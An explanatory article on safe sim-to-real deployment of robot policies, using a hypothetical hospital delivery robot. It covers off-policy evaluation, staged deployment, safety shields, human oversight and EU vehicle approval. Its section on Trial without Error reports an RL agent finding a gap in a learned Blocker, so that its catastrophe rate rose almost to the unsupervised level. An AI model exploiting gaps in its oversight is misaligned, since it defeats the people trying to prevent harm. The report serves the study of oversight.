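The hospital could measure how often a robot collides under a new policy by running it in the wards, but each trial would put patients at risk of a collision. If a robot already works there under a trusted *baseline policy*, engineers can use the records of its thousands of real trips to estimate how the new *candidate policy* would perform before it makes any real trips. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

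### Reweighting the baseline's records

Suppose the robot can pass a lift door slowly or fast. The baseline passes slowly with probability 0.8 and fast with probability 0.2, while the candidate does each with probability 0.5. On average, a slow pass costs 0.005 collisions and a fast one 0.04. Running the candidate would therefore give an average cost of

0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.0225.

The baseline's records contain too many slow passes and too few fast ones to show this directly. *Importance weighting* corrects the imbalance by multiplying each recorded cost by the candidate's probability of the action divided by the baseline's. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a slow pass and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a fast one, so the weighted average is

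0.8 × 0.625 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.0225.

The baseline's own average is 0.012, so the hospital learns that the candidate would collide almost twice as often without having to run it.

This calculation doesn't use a simulator. The recorded costs came from the real floor and motors, so they already include the effects of wheel slip and motor delay. Longer runs don't require a simulator either. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the real transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel out of the weight.

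### Why the candidate must stay close to the baseline

In a run with several decisions, the weights multiply. If the robot chooses between slow and fast ten times and drives fast every time, the weight is 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The candidate would do this about once in 1,000 runs, but the baseline does it about once in 10 million. The records will almost certainly contain no such run, but if they contain one, it will dominate the estimate.

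Dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of the candidate's own runs that would be as informative. Over ten decisions, the average squared weight is about 87, so 1,000 baseline runs are equivalent to only about 12 candidate runs. If the candidate drove fast with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5, the largest possible weight would be 9.3, and the same records would be equivalent to about 860 candidate runs.

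*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how much large weights can loosen a confidence bound. Its example uses 100,000 runs of a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, with 20 decisions per run. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was 316, and the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. A standard formula that depends on the largest possible value gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a return that can't be below 0. Capping every weighted return at a threshold gave a lower bound of 0.154. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound computed this way is still valid for the return.

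### High-confidence policy improvement

In the same year, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of bound into a rule for accepting or rejecting a new policy:

1. The program uses a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate.
2. It uses the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
3. If the bound reaches a required level, such as the baseline's own return, the program accepts the candidate. Otherwise the baseline stays in use.

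The program tests only one candidate because testing several would raise the chance of accepting a bad one.

In the car task, the strictest version of the method could find an improvement from 900 runs, and a version based on the bootstrap could do so from as few as 50. The method accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials, below the permitted 5%. Testing takes far more data when the outcome is rare. In the earlier paper's simulation of online advertising, the candidate policy raised the chance of a click from 0.38% to 0.43% per advertisement, and showing with 95% confidence that it was better took 2 million recorded runs.

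A supervisor who expects to approve many updates needs to know how the risk of accepting a bad policy grows with repeated tests. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy was at most twice the error rate of a single test, however many tests were run. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to k times the single-test error rate for k tests. At 5% per test, the limit reaches 100% at 20 tests, so it no longer guarantees anything.

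### A bound that stays valid at every check

The 2015 tests also fix the amount of data in advance, so they don't allow for repeated checks. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas solve this in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. They explain the method as a series of bets.

The idea is easiest to follow with a robot's own trips, which need no weights. Someone starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the robot collides on 1% of its trips. After each trip, the capital is multiplied by

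1 + λ(0.01 − Y),

where Y is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a clean trip multiplies the capital by 1.005 and a collision multiplies it by 0.505. If the true rate is 1%, these bets break even on average, and if it is higher, they lose money. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every trip and approve the robot as soon as the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving a robot that collides on 1% of its trips or more.

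The capital reaches 20 after 601 trips without a collision, or after 739 trips if one of them has a collision. With the largest allowed bet, λ = 1/0.99, it reaches 20 after 299 collision-free trips, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single collision reduces it to zero.

Karampatziakis and colleagues use these bounds for *gated deployment*. The baseline runs and collects data, and the candidate replaces it once the data rule out that the baseline is better. Their method covers only one-step decisions, such as which advertisement to show. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) and *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) develop such bounds further, also for one-step decisions.

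### How Dejavu tests a candidate

Tangri and Calliess extend the approach to tasks with many steps, using candidates trained in a simulator. Their method, Dejavu, works as follows:

1. The program trains the candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising differences from it. It then freezes the candidate.
2. For each recorded baseline run, it calculates the weighted cost X = Σ γᵗ · min(ρₜ, ρ_max) · cₜ over the H recorded steps. Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and ρₜ is the product of the weights of all actions up to that step. Later actions are left out because they can't have caused the cost.
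3. It uses bets like those above to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average of X.
4. It adds γᴴ·c_max/(1 − γ), the most that costs after the end of the recording could contribute.
5. If the total is at or below the cost limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline. If not, the old baseline makes more runs and the program checks again, up to a preset number of runs. It can stop early if the candidate looks unlikely to pass.

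The simulator affects only which candidates reach the test. A bad simulator produces more candidates that fail, which wastes real data, but it doesn't make a dangerous candidate more likely to pass.

To apply this to its 1% limit, the hospital can count only the first collision on each trip and leave out the discount, so that the average cost equals the collision rate. Tangri and Calliess set ρ_max to about 2.7 in their experiments. With that setting and a 5% error rate, the hospital would need about 1,600 baseline trips, or about a month's work at 50 trips a day, even if none of them included a collision. Showing that the candidate meets the limit would take fewer of its own trips, but a trusted robot makes the baseline trips as part of its normal work.

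Candidates with costs near the limit need more data. One of the paper's tasks has a cost limit of 5. The paper's formula implies that the first test would need at least 700 runs on average for a candidate with a weighted cost of 2, and at least 2,100 for one with a weighted cost of 4. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a candidate is dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a wide confidence interval as a sign that the data can't support a confident conclusion.

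A *doubly robust* estimate can reduce the noise by correcting a model's predictions with the real records. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), this made it possible to accept candidates that differed more from the baseline. Tangri and Calliess decided against it because it triples the range of possible values in their test, so the test needs more data even if the model is good.

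### The danger in clipping the weights

Capping the weights at ρ_max is called *clipping*. It was harmless for a lower bound on reward, but it can make an upper bound on cost too low. In the lift example, clipping the weights at 1 would reduce the estimate from 0.0225 to 0.0105, so the candidate would look safer than the baseline.

Dejavu's guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds ρ_max. The engineers can check this by averaging the clipped weights, because unclipped weights average 1. In the paper's three tasks, the averages were 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so some weights were clipped and the guarantee didn't strictly apply. The paper also bounds the resulting error. If the average were 0.80 at every step of the first task, the cost estimate could be up to 20 too low, although the cost limit is only 5. The real error was probably far smaller, because this figure assumes the highest possible cost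 wherever clipping occurs, but a supervisor couldn't rule out a serious underestimate from the average alone.

### One error budget for all future updates

Dejavu spreads a fixed *lifetime budget* over all future tests, however many there are. In the simplest version, test number k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, so the first test gets 1/2 and the second 1/6. These shares add up to 1. With a budget of 7.5%, the first test may have a 3.75% chance of wrongly promoting a dangerous candidate, and the tenth may have a chance of about 0.07%. Later tests therefore need modestly more evidence. The capital has to reach 27 in the first test and about 1,470 in the tenth, which takes a little over twice as many runs at the same growth rate.

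The full method wastes less of the error budget. When a candidate passes, its share of the budget goes to the next test. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because passing a safe candidate is not an error, and passing a dangerous one has already broken the guarantee. When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same records. After a long series of promotions, each test still has an error rate of nearly 5% instead of one that shrinks towards zero.

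### Results in three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. In the first, a two-legged robot runs as fast as it can but is penalised for exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In the second, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard zones. In the third, it crosses a small frozen lake with icy tiles. The training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. For example, the "production" version of the second task had stronger motors than the simulator and a one-step delay that the simulator left out.

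These production environments were themselves simulations, so the results show how the test behaves when the two sets of dynamics differ in known ways, but not how it behaves with real cameras, worn gears or patients.

| Method | How it updates the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in the simulator, tests on baseline records | Met its safety guarantee, with more reward than the other safe methods |
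| SPiDR | Trains cautiously in the simulator, deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Trains and tests on baseline records | Safe, but hardly improved |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Trains directly in production | Highest reward, but often exceeded the cost limit |

The guarantee allowed a 10% chance of ever using a dangerous policy, made up of the 7.5% budget and 2.5% for the first policy. Twenty training runs are too few to confirm this, because even with no failures the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%.

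The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the new test, because Dejavu's candidates also had 4.1 million steps of simulated training each. SPiDR needed no production data after the researchers set its degree of caution, but they chose that setting by trying several values in production. Dejavu didn't need this tuning, but it used an average of 9.57 million production steps in the running task, or more than 9,000 runs. The hospital's robot would need about six months to make that many trips.

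The frozen-lake result also depends on when a run ends. With recordings of 100 steps, the allowance for later costs would be about 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4, so the test could pass a candidate only if runs ended within those 100 steps and had no later costs.

### What the guarantee assumes

**The baseline must sometimes take each action the candidate might take.** If the baseline always passed the lift slowly, the weight of a slow pass would be 0.5 and the estimated cost would be 0.0025, a ninth of the true cost. The average weight would be 0.5 instead of 1, which would alert the engineers to the problem. Many controllers always choose the same action in a given situation, so engineers can't use their records to test a candidate that chooses differently. The engineers could add randomness to the baseline, but they would have to check that it was still safe.

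**The records don't influence the choice of candidate.** The engineers can't fit the simulator to the current baseline's records and then test the candidate on those same records. If they use one candidate's failure to adjust the next, they have to collect new records for the next test.

Tangri and Calliess's method assumes that **the runs are independent**, though they acknowledge that many real systems run continuously, without fresh starts. Tests on the robot's own trips need independence too, but a low battery can carry over from one trip to the next.

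**The test assumes that the real dynamics don't change.** Records from the summer can't show how a faster robot copes with wet floors in winter. Porters may also behave differently once they notice that the robot is faster. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "typically false", particularly in digital marketing. The hospital could use only recent records and repeat the test after a major change, such as a new floor, but it would then have less data.

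### Starting without a baseline

If no robot works in the hospital yet, the engineers need a baseline first. Records of porters pushing trolleys can't provide one, because nobody knows the probability with which a porter would have chosen each action. Tangri and Calliess train a first policy in simulation under a much stricter limit (0.5 instead of 5 in the running task), then test it on its own production runs using the same kind of betting bound. They chose the stricter limit by testing policies under the worst production conditions, which the hospital couldn't do without knowing those conditions.

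This again means testing an unproven policy in the real world, although a cautious one. At the paper's 2.5% error rate, the hospital would need at least 368 trips without a collision to show that the first policy meets its collision limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that a policy must meet the safety requirements of a working system as soon as it starts collecting new data. A slow, hand-written controller may be a better first baseline than a trained network, because engineers can more easily predict what it will do.

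The hospital can then move towards faster driving in small steps, with each approved candidate becoming the next baseline. Suppose the first baseline drives fast 20% of the time and each candidate may raise that share by at most a quarter of its current value. Reaching 50% would take five approved candidates, each tested on a fresh set of at least 1,600 trips. At 50 trips a day, the process would take more than five months, and longer if all five tests share one error budget.

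## The first real runs under human supervision

Recorded data can show that a candidate policy is worth trying, but eventually the policy has to control the real robot. Abel and colleagues described a protocol with a single switch from the simulator to full access. The hospital can instead grant access in stages, so that an early mistake does little harm. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

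| Stage | What the candidate may do | What the team records | What permits the next stage | What sends the candidate back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Propose actions while the trusted robot drives | Disagreements, late decisions, unfamiliar observations | 500 trips in which staff find no dangerous proposal | A dangerous proposal (back to the simulator) |
| Restricted speed and space | Drive in a closed corridor among empty beds and foam figures, at 0.3 m/s and later up to 1 m/s | Stopping distances, close passes, actions that safety software replaced | 300 runs without contact, with stopping distances close to the simulator's predictions | Contact, or a prediction error that grows with speed (back to the simulator) |
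| Human ready to stop | Deliver in quiet wards at up to 0.5 m/s, with a person walking alongside | Every stop, and whether it was necessary | 299 trips without a collision or a necessary stop | A collision or necessary stop (back to the corridor, or to the simulator if the cause lies in the policy) |
| Wider conditions | Drive faster, in busy wards or on wet floors, with one change at a time | The same, separately for each condition | A separate test for each condition | A failure (back to the conditions that the robot has already passed) |

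As in the earlier tests, repeated attempts at a stage have to share an error budget.

### Replay without control

During replay, the trusted robot does its normal work, or a porter steers it by remote control. The candidate receives the same sensor readings, and a program records its commands without sending them to the motors. The team then reviews the moments when those commands differ most from what the robot actually did. If the candidate would have kept driving where the trusted robot stopped for a bed, someone who knows the ward decides whether that would have been dangerous.

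Replay works even when a porter is steering because, unlike importance weighting, it doesn't require knowing the probability of each action. The team can also use it to check whether the policy makes its decisions in time on the robot's own computer, and how often the robot enters areas that a blind-spot map marks as risky.

The candidate's errors can't build up during replay, because it isn't driving. Suppose it would steer 1 cm too far to the left at every step. The trusted robot stays in the middle of the corridor, so the log shows only a 1 cm disagreement at each step. With the candidate in control, the robot could be 30 cm off after 30 steps. Replay also can't reveal motor delay or wheel slip, because the candidate's commands have no effect.

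### Limits that loosen with good behaviour

Once the candidate controls the motors, the team has to decide how fast or forcefully the robot may move. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, presented an early method that sets such a limit from the robot's own record. They assume that damage happens only when the robot breaks a safety rule, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T (the most turning force a motor may apply). If the robot breaks the rule on a share p of time steps, the expected damage is at most p × T, after choosing suitable units. The limit therefore has to satisfy

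p × T ≤ D,

where D is the expected damage that the team will tolerate. The program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the robot a few times under the current limit and measures p.
2. It updates the policy, which is still learning.
3. It estimates how much p could rise. It adds the probability that the policy asked for more torque than the limit allowed, and the share of actions that the update may have changed. To be cautious, it treats all of these actions as unsafe.
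4. It sets T to D divided by this higher estimate of p, but never raises T by more than 5% at once.

With D = 0.5, an estimate of 50% gives a limit of 1 newton-metre, and an estimate of 20% gives 2.5. If the robot gets worse, the limit automatically tightens again.

Held and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with an arm whose masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller than in training. The method kept the expected damage within its limit, while a fixed torque limit of 3 newton-metres led to much more damage in the early rounds. When they left out either allowance in step 3, the damage exceeded its limit. The caution takes time, since raising the torque limit from 0.1 to 3 newton-metres at 5% per round requires at least 70 rounds, or about an hour of movement.

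The researchers then had a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, swirl a full cup of almonds. Over 8.3 minutes it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. But the real arm had much more friction than the simulated one, so they had to start T at 1.8 newton-metres to get it moving. This removed a safeguard, because D was only 1.3. When T starts below D, even a robot that breaks the rule on every step stays within the limit. With T at 1.8, a robot that broke the rule on more than 72% of steps would have exceeded it. That didn't happen in the three test runs, but the extra friction made the first run riskier than intended.

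For the delivery robot, it makes more sense to limit speed than torque. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed v, so the hospital might require p × v² ≤ 0.01, where p is the share of trips on which the robot passes within 20 cm of a person or bed. This would allow close passes on 11% of trips at 0.3 m/s, 4% at 0.5 m/s, and 1% at 1 m/s.

Slow driving can hide a motor delay, so the engineers should compare the robot's stopping distance with the simulator's prediction each time they raise the speed limit. If the simulator predicts 10 cm at 0.5 m/s and the robot needs 14 cm, they should find out why before they let it go faster.

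A robot can also have limits on where it may act. In Agentic RSR, in which AI agents write the control programs, Li and colleagues placed checks between the program and the robot. These verify the camera's calibration and block any action that is too large or would leave a safe workspace defined for the task. Calibration matters to the hospital because knocking a camera 3 degrees sideways shifts the estimated position of a bed 5 metres away by about 26 cm.

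### Replacing an unsafe action

A speed limit makes a bad action less harmful but doesn't prevent it. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) used a safety program that checks each action before the car carries it out. They tested it on a racing car a tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. Ten times a second, the program predicts where the agent's chosen action will take the car. If the result is unsafe, the program steers the car towards the middle of the track instead.

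To find the safe states, the program divides the track into 2.5 cm squares and the car's heading into 41 angles. It starts by treating every state on the track as safe. It then removes any state from which none of nine steering angles leads to another safe state, and repeats this until no more can be removed. This rules out states in which the car hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. A delivery robot that needs 30 cm to stop would be in such a state if it were 20 cm from a wall and heading straight for it at 1 m/s.

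The car's agent started with no training, even in simulation. At first the safety program replaced most of its actions, but after 300 to 400 steps it did so much less often. Training took two laps (about 800 steps, or 10 minutes), and the car did not crash. The researchers then switched off the safety program, and the agent drove a lap in 32.5 seconds. An agent trained for 30,000 steps in simulation took 35.5 seconds. The two agents had different reward functions, which may explain part of the difference.

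While such a program works, even a terrible policy doesn't crash, so the hospital has to judge the policy by how often the program replaces its actions.

The program predicts using a model of the car, and that model can have the same flaws as the simulator. In this experiment, the model ignored sideways slip at the start of each prediction, the speed was constant, and the track had no moving obstacles. On a wet floor, a safety program that assumes a stopping distance of 30 cm could approve an action that ends in a collision. The hospital should use the longest stopping distance its engineers have measured, plus a margin.

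### Returning to a safe position

For many tasks, nobody can write down the set of safe states. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate, from camera images and the robot's joint positions, how likely a hazard is and how soon it may occur. The network makes separate estimates for the robot's body (such as a collision or a jammed arm) and for objects (such as a dropped cup). About once a second, another network uses these estimates to decide whether to let the robot continue, save its current position as a safe waypoint, or move the arm back to a saved waypoint. After the arm moves back, the policy tries again, and the new attempt may go differently because these policies choose their actions partly at random.

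The table gives results for one policy in simulation, averaged over 24 tasks with 16 runs each.

| | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Return to a waypoint, by fixed rules | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Moving back helped more than just trying another action, because a wedged arm may stay wedged whatever it does next. A version that simply stopped at each predicted hazard completed almost no tasks.

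Lou and colleagues also tested SafeLoop on real robot arms, which folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. They retrained the hazard predictor on labelled real images but kept the network that chooses among the three options as trained in simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the policy completed about as many tasks as before. With so few runs, such a percentage is uncertain. For example, a fall from 9 runs with a hazard to 2 would be a 78% reduction, but 2 in 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%.

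SafeLoop can't undo an irreversible change, such as a broken cup. A waypoint is only a position where the predicted risk was low, with no formal guarantee. A policy that always makes the same mistake will repeat it. The method also suits an arm at a table better than a robot in a corridor. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot travels a metre between decisions, and backing up could take it into a patient walking behind it.

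### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A person walking beside the robot can recognise dangers that no program checks for, but each time they stop it, they make its record harder to interpret. Suppose the robot would collide on 2% of trips, twice the hospital's limit, and the person prevents nine out of ten of those collisions. The robot then collides on 0.2% of trips and has a 55% chance of completing 299 trips without a collision. Without the person, that chance would be 0.2%. The hospital should therefore count every necessary stop as a collision and treat doubtful stops as necessary.

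Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether software could learn to do this person's job. They used Atari games in which they had declared certain outcomes to be catastrophes:

1. A human watches every frame while an untrained agent plays a slowed-down game. If the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the human substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
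2. A program trains a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict which actions the human would block. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
3. The Blocker replaces the human and the game returns to full speed. The agent keeps learning, and the Blocker keeps watching it.

The human phase lasted 4.5 hours. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. Agents with oversight caused none in either game, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker also worked for other agents, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

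The Blocker, which was trained on human labels, failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of that level and earn more points. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues went well for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't classify this as a catastrophe, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

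In all three games, the human could prevent a catastrophe at the last moment, but this isn't always possible. A Pong player often loses a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. A porter can stop the delivery robot before it hits a bed, but may not notice that it has turned into a corridor where it will later block an emergency team.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents never stopped causing them, because after a long period without catastrophes they forgot the penalty. In Pong, a trained agent that kept learning still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers stopped the learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, it attempted none. This supports the hospital's rule that the policy on the robot must not change after it passes its tests.

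### How much watching a classifier needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's working time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person had to watch for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, the same calculation gives 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

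The Blocker still saves a lot of work compared with having a human watch all of training. In Space Invaders, the human labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, and the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final performance. The paper estimates that overseeing all of training would take 125 hours. At the human's rate of about 10,000 frames an hour, it would take 500. The difference may be because the agent acted only on every fourth frame.

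The hospital faces the problem in the 110-day estimate, because its robot will already be fairly safe when it reaches the wards. If it attempts something dangerous on 1 trip in 1,000, collecting 120 examples would take 120,000 trips, or more than six years at 50 trips a day. Agents that seek out catastrophes would provide examples faster, and so would staged encounters in the closed corridor. Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the human rest while the agent is far from danger, but then the program that calls the human back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

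### Learning from corrections

The person who stops the robot can also demonstrate what it should have done. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation to perform four furniture-assembly steps. A human watched the real robot arm and took over with a hand-held controller when it made a mistake or got stuck. A second network, the *residual policy*, learned the difference between where the arm was before each correction and where the human moved it. It also learned when a correction was needed, and the original policy acted alone the rest of the time.

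| Task | Runs with corrections | Corrections | Success in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise the tabletop | 20 | 62 | 100% |
| Reach and grasp a leg | 100 | 434 | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 90 | 489 | 45% |
| Screw it in | 17 | 58 | 85% |

The average success rate was 81%. Retraining the whole policy on the corrections worked less well, because it tended to erase what the policy had learned in simulation. Deliberately noisy corrections still gave an average of 76%. Insertion succeeded in fewer than half the trials, even though it had received the most corrections.

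Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GeCo-SRT*, started with much weaker policies. They transferred policies for four tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a plug, and tested each one 30 times. Without corrections, the average success rate was 3.1%. With 60 corrected runs per task, their version of TRANSIC reached 38.3% and their own method reached 50.0%. The 38.3% can't be compared directly with the original 81% because the robot and tasks were different. Jiang and colleagues also warn that their method needs a reasonably good policy from simulation.

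When the robot learned the four tasks one after another, so it could reuse earlier corrections, the average rose to 63.3%. But it also forgot some of what it had learned, and by the paper's measure, its success at stacking cubes fell by 72% of its original value as it learned other tasks. A delivery robot that learns from corrections in the children's ward could likewise get worse in the surgical ward, where it had already passed.

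Corrections can also come from a policy instead of a person. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) describes a correcting policy trained entirely in simulation. The policy raised the average success rate on five real tasks from 42% to 76% without any further training on the robot. It worked best when it received object positions instead of camera images, which differ more between simulation and reality.

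A corrected policy is a new policy, wherever the corrections came from. It has to go back to replay and pass the later stages again, including those in wards where the old version did well.

### The limits of the person watching

A human needs time to react. People took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge each frame in a slowed-down game of Pong, so that figure is only a rough guide to an emergency. If a porter took that long to react, the delivery robot would travel 80 cm at 1 m/s before braking and stop after a total of 1.1 metres. At 0.5 m/s it would stop after 50 cm. If a bed rolled out one metre ahead, the porter could prevent a collision at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Tests in the closed corridor must therefore show that the robot can stop by itself before anyone lets it drive at 1 m/s near patients.

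People make mistakes even when they are paying attention. Two of the researchers labeled the data in *Trial without Error* and knew what they were looking for, but correcting their errors still cut the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 20.

Long uneventful runs are a harder problem, and these experiments provide no direct evidence about them. The human in Pong had something to block about every two minutes, and the operators in *TRANSIC* made between four and five corrections per run, which kept them in practice. A porter beside a delivery robot that meets the hospital's limit might walk for two days without having to stop it. The porter might then react more slowly or less reliably than a researcher in a four-hour session.

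Early success can make the supervisor too confident. A robot that collides on 2% of trips has a 36% chance of completing its first 50 trips, a full day's work, without a collision. Much longer records can also mislead. In Road Runner, the agent found the gap in the Blocker only after 16 million frames, so the data at 10 million would have supported relaxing the checks. The delivery robot's policy doesn't keep learning, so it won't search for gaps in this way, but the people and floors around it can change.

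The hospital can test how well its supervisors react by staging surprises. At random times, a colleague pushes an empty bed into the robot's path, and the robot is ready to stop by itself if the porter doesn't react. The log shows the porter's reaction times and the share of surprises the porter missed. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, so the hospital shouldn't treat the porter as a perfect safeguard. Short shifts may help, and so may a button that the porter has to hold down for the robot to move. The button stops the robot if the porter walks away, but a distracted porter can still hold it down.

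### Widening the conditions

The team should change one condition at a time, because a failure after several changes is harder to explain. It might first run the robot during visiting hours at 0.5 m/s, then on wet floors at the same speed, and then raise the speed to 1 m/s on dry floors. If each change needs 299 trips without a collision or a necessary stop, the three tests take about 18 days at 50 trips a day. Driving at 1 m/s on wet floors needs its own test, starting in the closed corridor, even if the robot has passed the wet-floor and 1 m/s tests separately.

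Removing the porter also changes the conditions, because staff and visitors may give the robot more room when someone is walking beside it. The first trips without the porter should therefore be slow and in quiet wards, with a person watching by camera. A slow network delays a remote stop command, and the robot should stop by itself if it loses the connection.

The robot should lose permission to drive alone when something important changes. With new wheels or a new floor, it goes back to the closed corridor, and a new version of the policy goes back to replay. If the robot moves to another ward, it needs a porter alongside again, even if nothing about the robot has changed.

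## Handover decisions for cars, aircraft and software agents

The hospital in the hypothetical example set its own conditions for the delivery robot. In other cases, a public authority, a military test organisation or the company that built the agent may make the decision, and each gives different weight to simulated results.

| | Driverless cars in the EU | The X-62A, a modified F-16 | Software agents built on language models |
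|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national approval authority | The US Air Force | Usually the developer or the business that uses the agent |
| On what evidence | Safety documents, audits, simulation, track and road tests | Simulation, then flights with safety pilots aboard | Tests with simulated users and imitation tools, then limited real use |
| What simulation may count for | Part of the case, within limits that the manufacturer has to justify | A reason to begin flight tests | Largely up to the company |
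| What happens afterwards | Accident reports and a yearly review | More flights, with software changes in between | Monitoring and frequent updates |

### Physical tests for driverless cars

European authorities approve a type of vehicle, and the approval covers every vehicle of that type. For driverless vehicles they follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning that the overall risk to passengers and other road users is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The cars in RAND's early scenario, which were 10% safer than the average driver, might meet that standard if anyone could show that they were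 that much safer.

Simulation can supply part of the evidence for approval, but the authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, leaving out those that don't apply to the vehicle's intended conditions. On a track, the vehicle has to avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the car in front swerves. It must also drive over a manhole lid or a small branch without braking hard, which should catch the "timid paranoiac" Evans warned about. Tests of junctions and traffic rules take place on real roads.

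The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the authority then chooses the speeds, positions and other values for the tests. The manufacturer therefore knows what kinds of test to expect but can't tune the software to the exact values. Testers may also induce faults to check that the vehicle stops itself safely.

These tests can expose a serious defect, but they are far too few to show that the accident rate is low. To assess rare failures, the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's analysis and simulations, and on what happens after the car goes on sale.

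### What makes a simulation credible

The manufacturer must show that its *toolchain*, the combination of simulation programs it uses, is credible before it can use simulated results as evidence. The assessment also sets the range of conditions in which the manufacturer can rely on those programs for evidence. Many of the requirements resemble checks that the hospital's engineers would make.

| EU requirement | What it could mean for the delivery robot's simulator |
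|---|---|
| Search a wide range of inputs for unstable or unrealistic behaviour | Drive the robot at walls and beds at many speeds and angles, and look for impossible transitions |
| Estimate the numerical errors and keep them small | Halve the time step and see whether the stopping distance changes |
| Find the parameters that most affect the results | Vary friction, load and delay separately, and measure the most influential one most carefully |
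| Compare simulated and real results on chosen measures | Compare stopping distances and the share of beds that the robot detects |
| Carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the results, and add safety margins | Repeat the simulation across the plausible range of friction and delay |
| Store every version that produced evidence, and make random runs repeatable | Record the simulator version and random seed for each trip |

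The delivery robot illustrates the fifth requirement. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², it stops in 30 cm from 1 m/s. If the engineers know only that the delay is between 0.08 and 0.12 seconds and the deceleration between 2 and 3 m/s², the stopping distance could be from about 25 to 37 cm. They should require the robot to leave at least 37 cm to stop, even if the best estimate is 30 cm.

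The manufacturer also has to try to separate randomness that nobody can remove from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Where a visitor will step next is partly random, but engineers could measure the grip of a particular floor. For errors in the simulator's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. Using a second simulator follows the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because two models may leave out the same mechanism.

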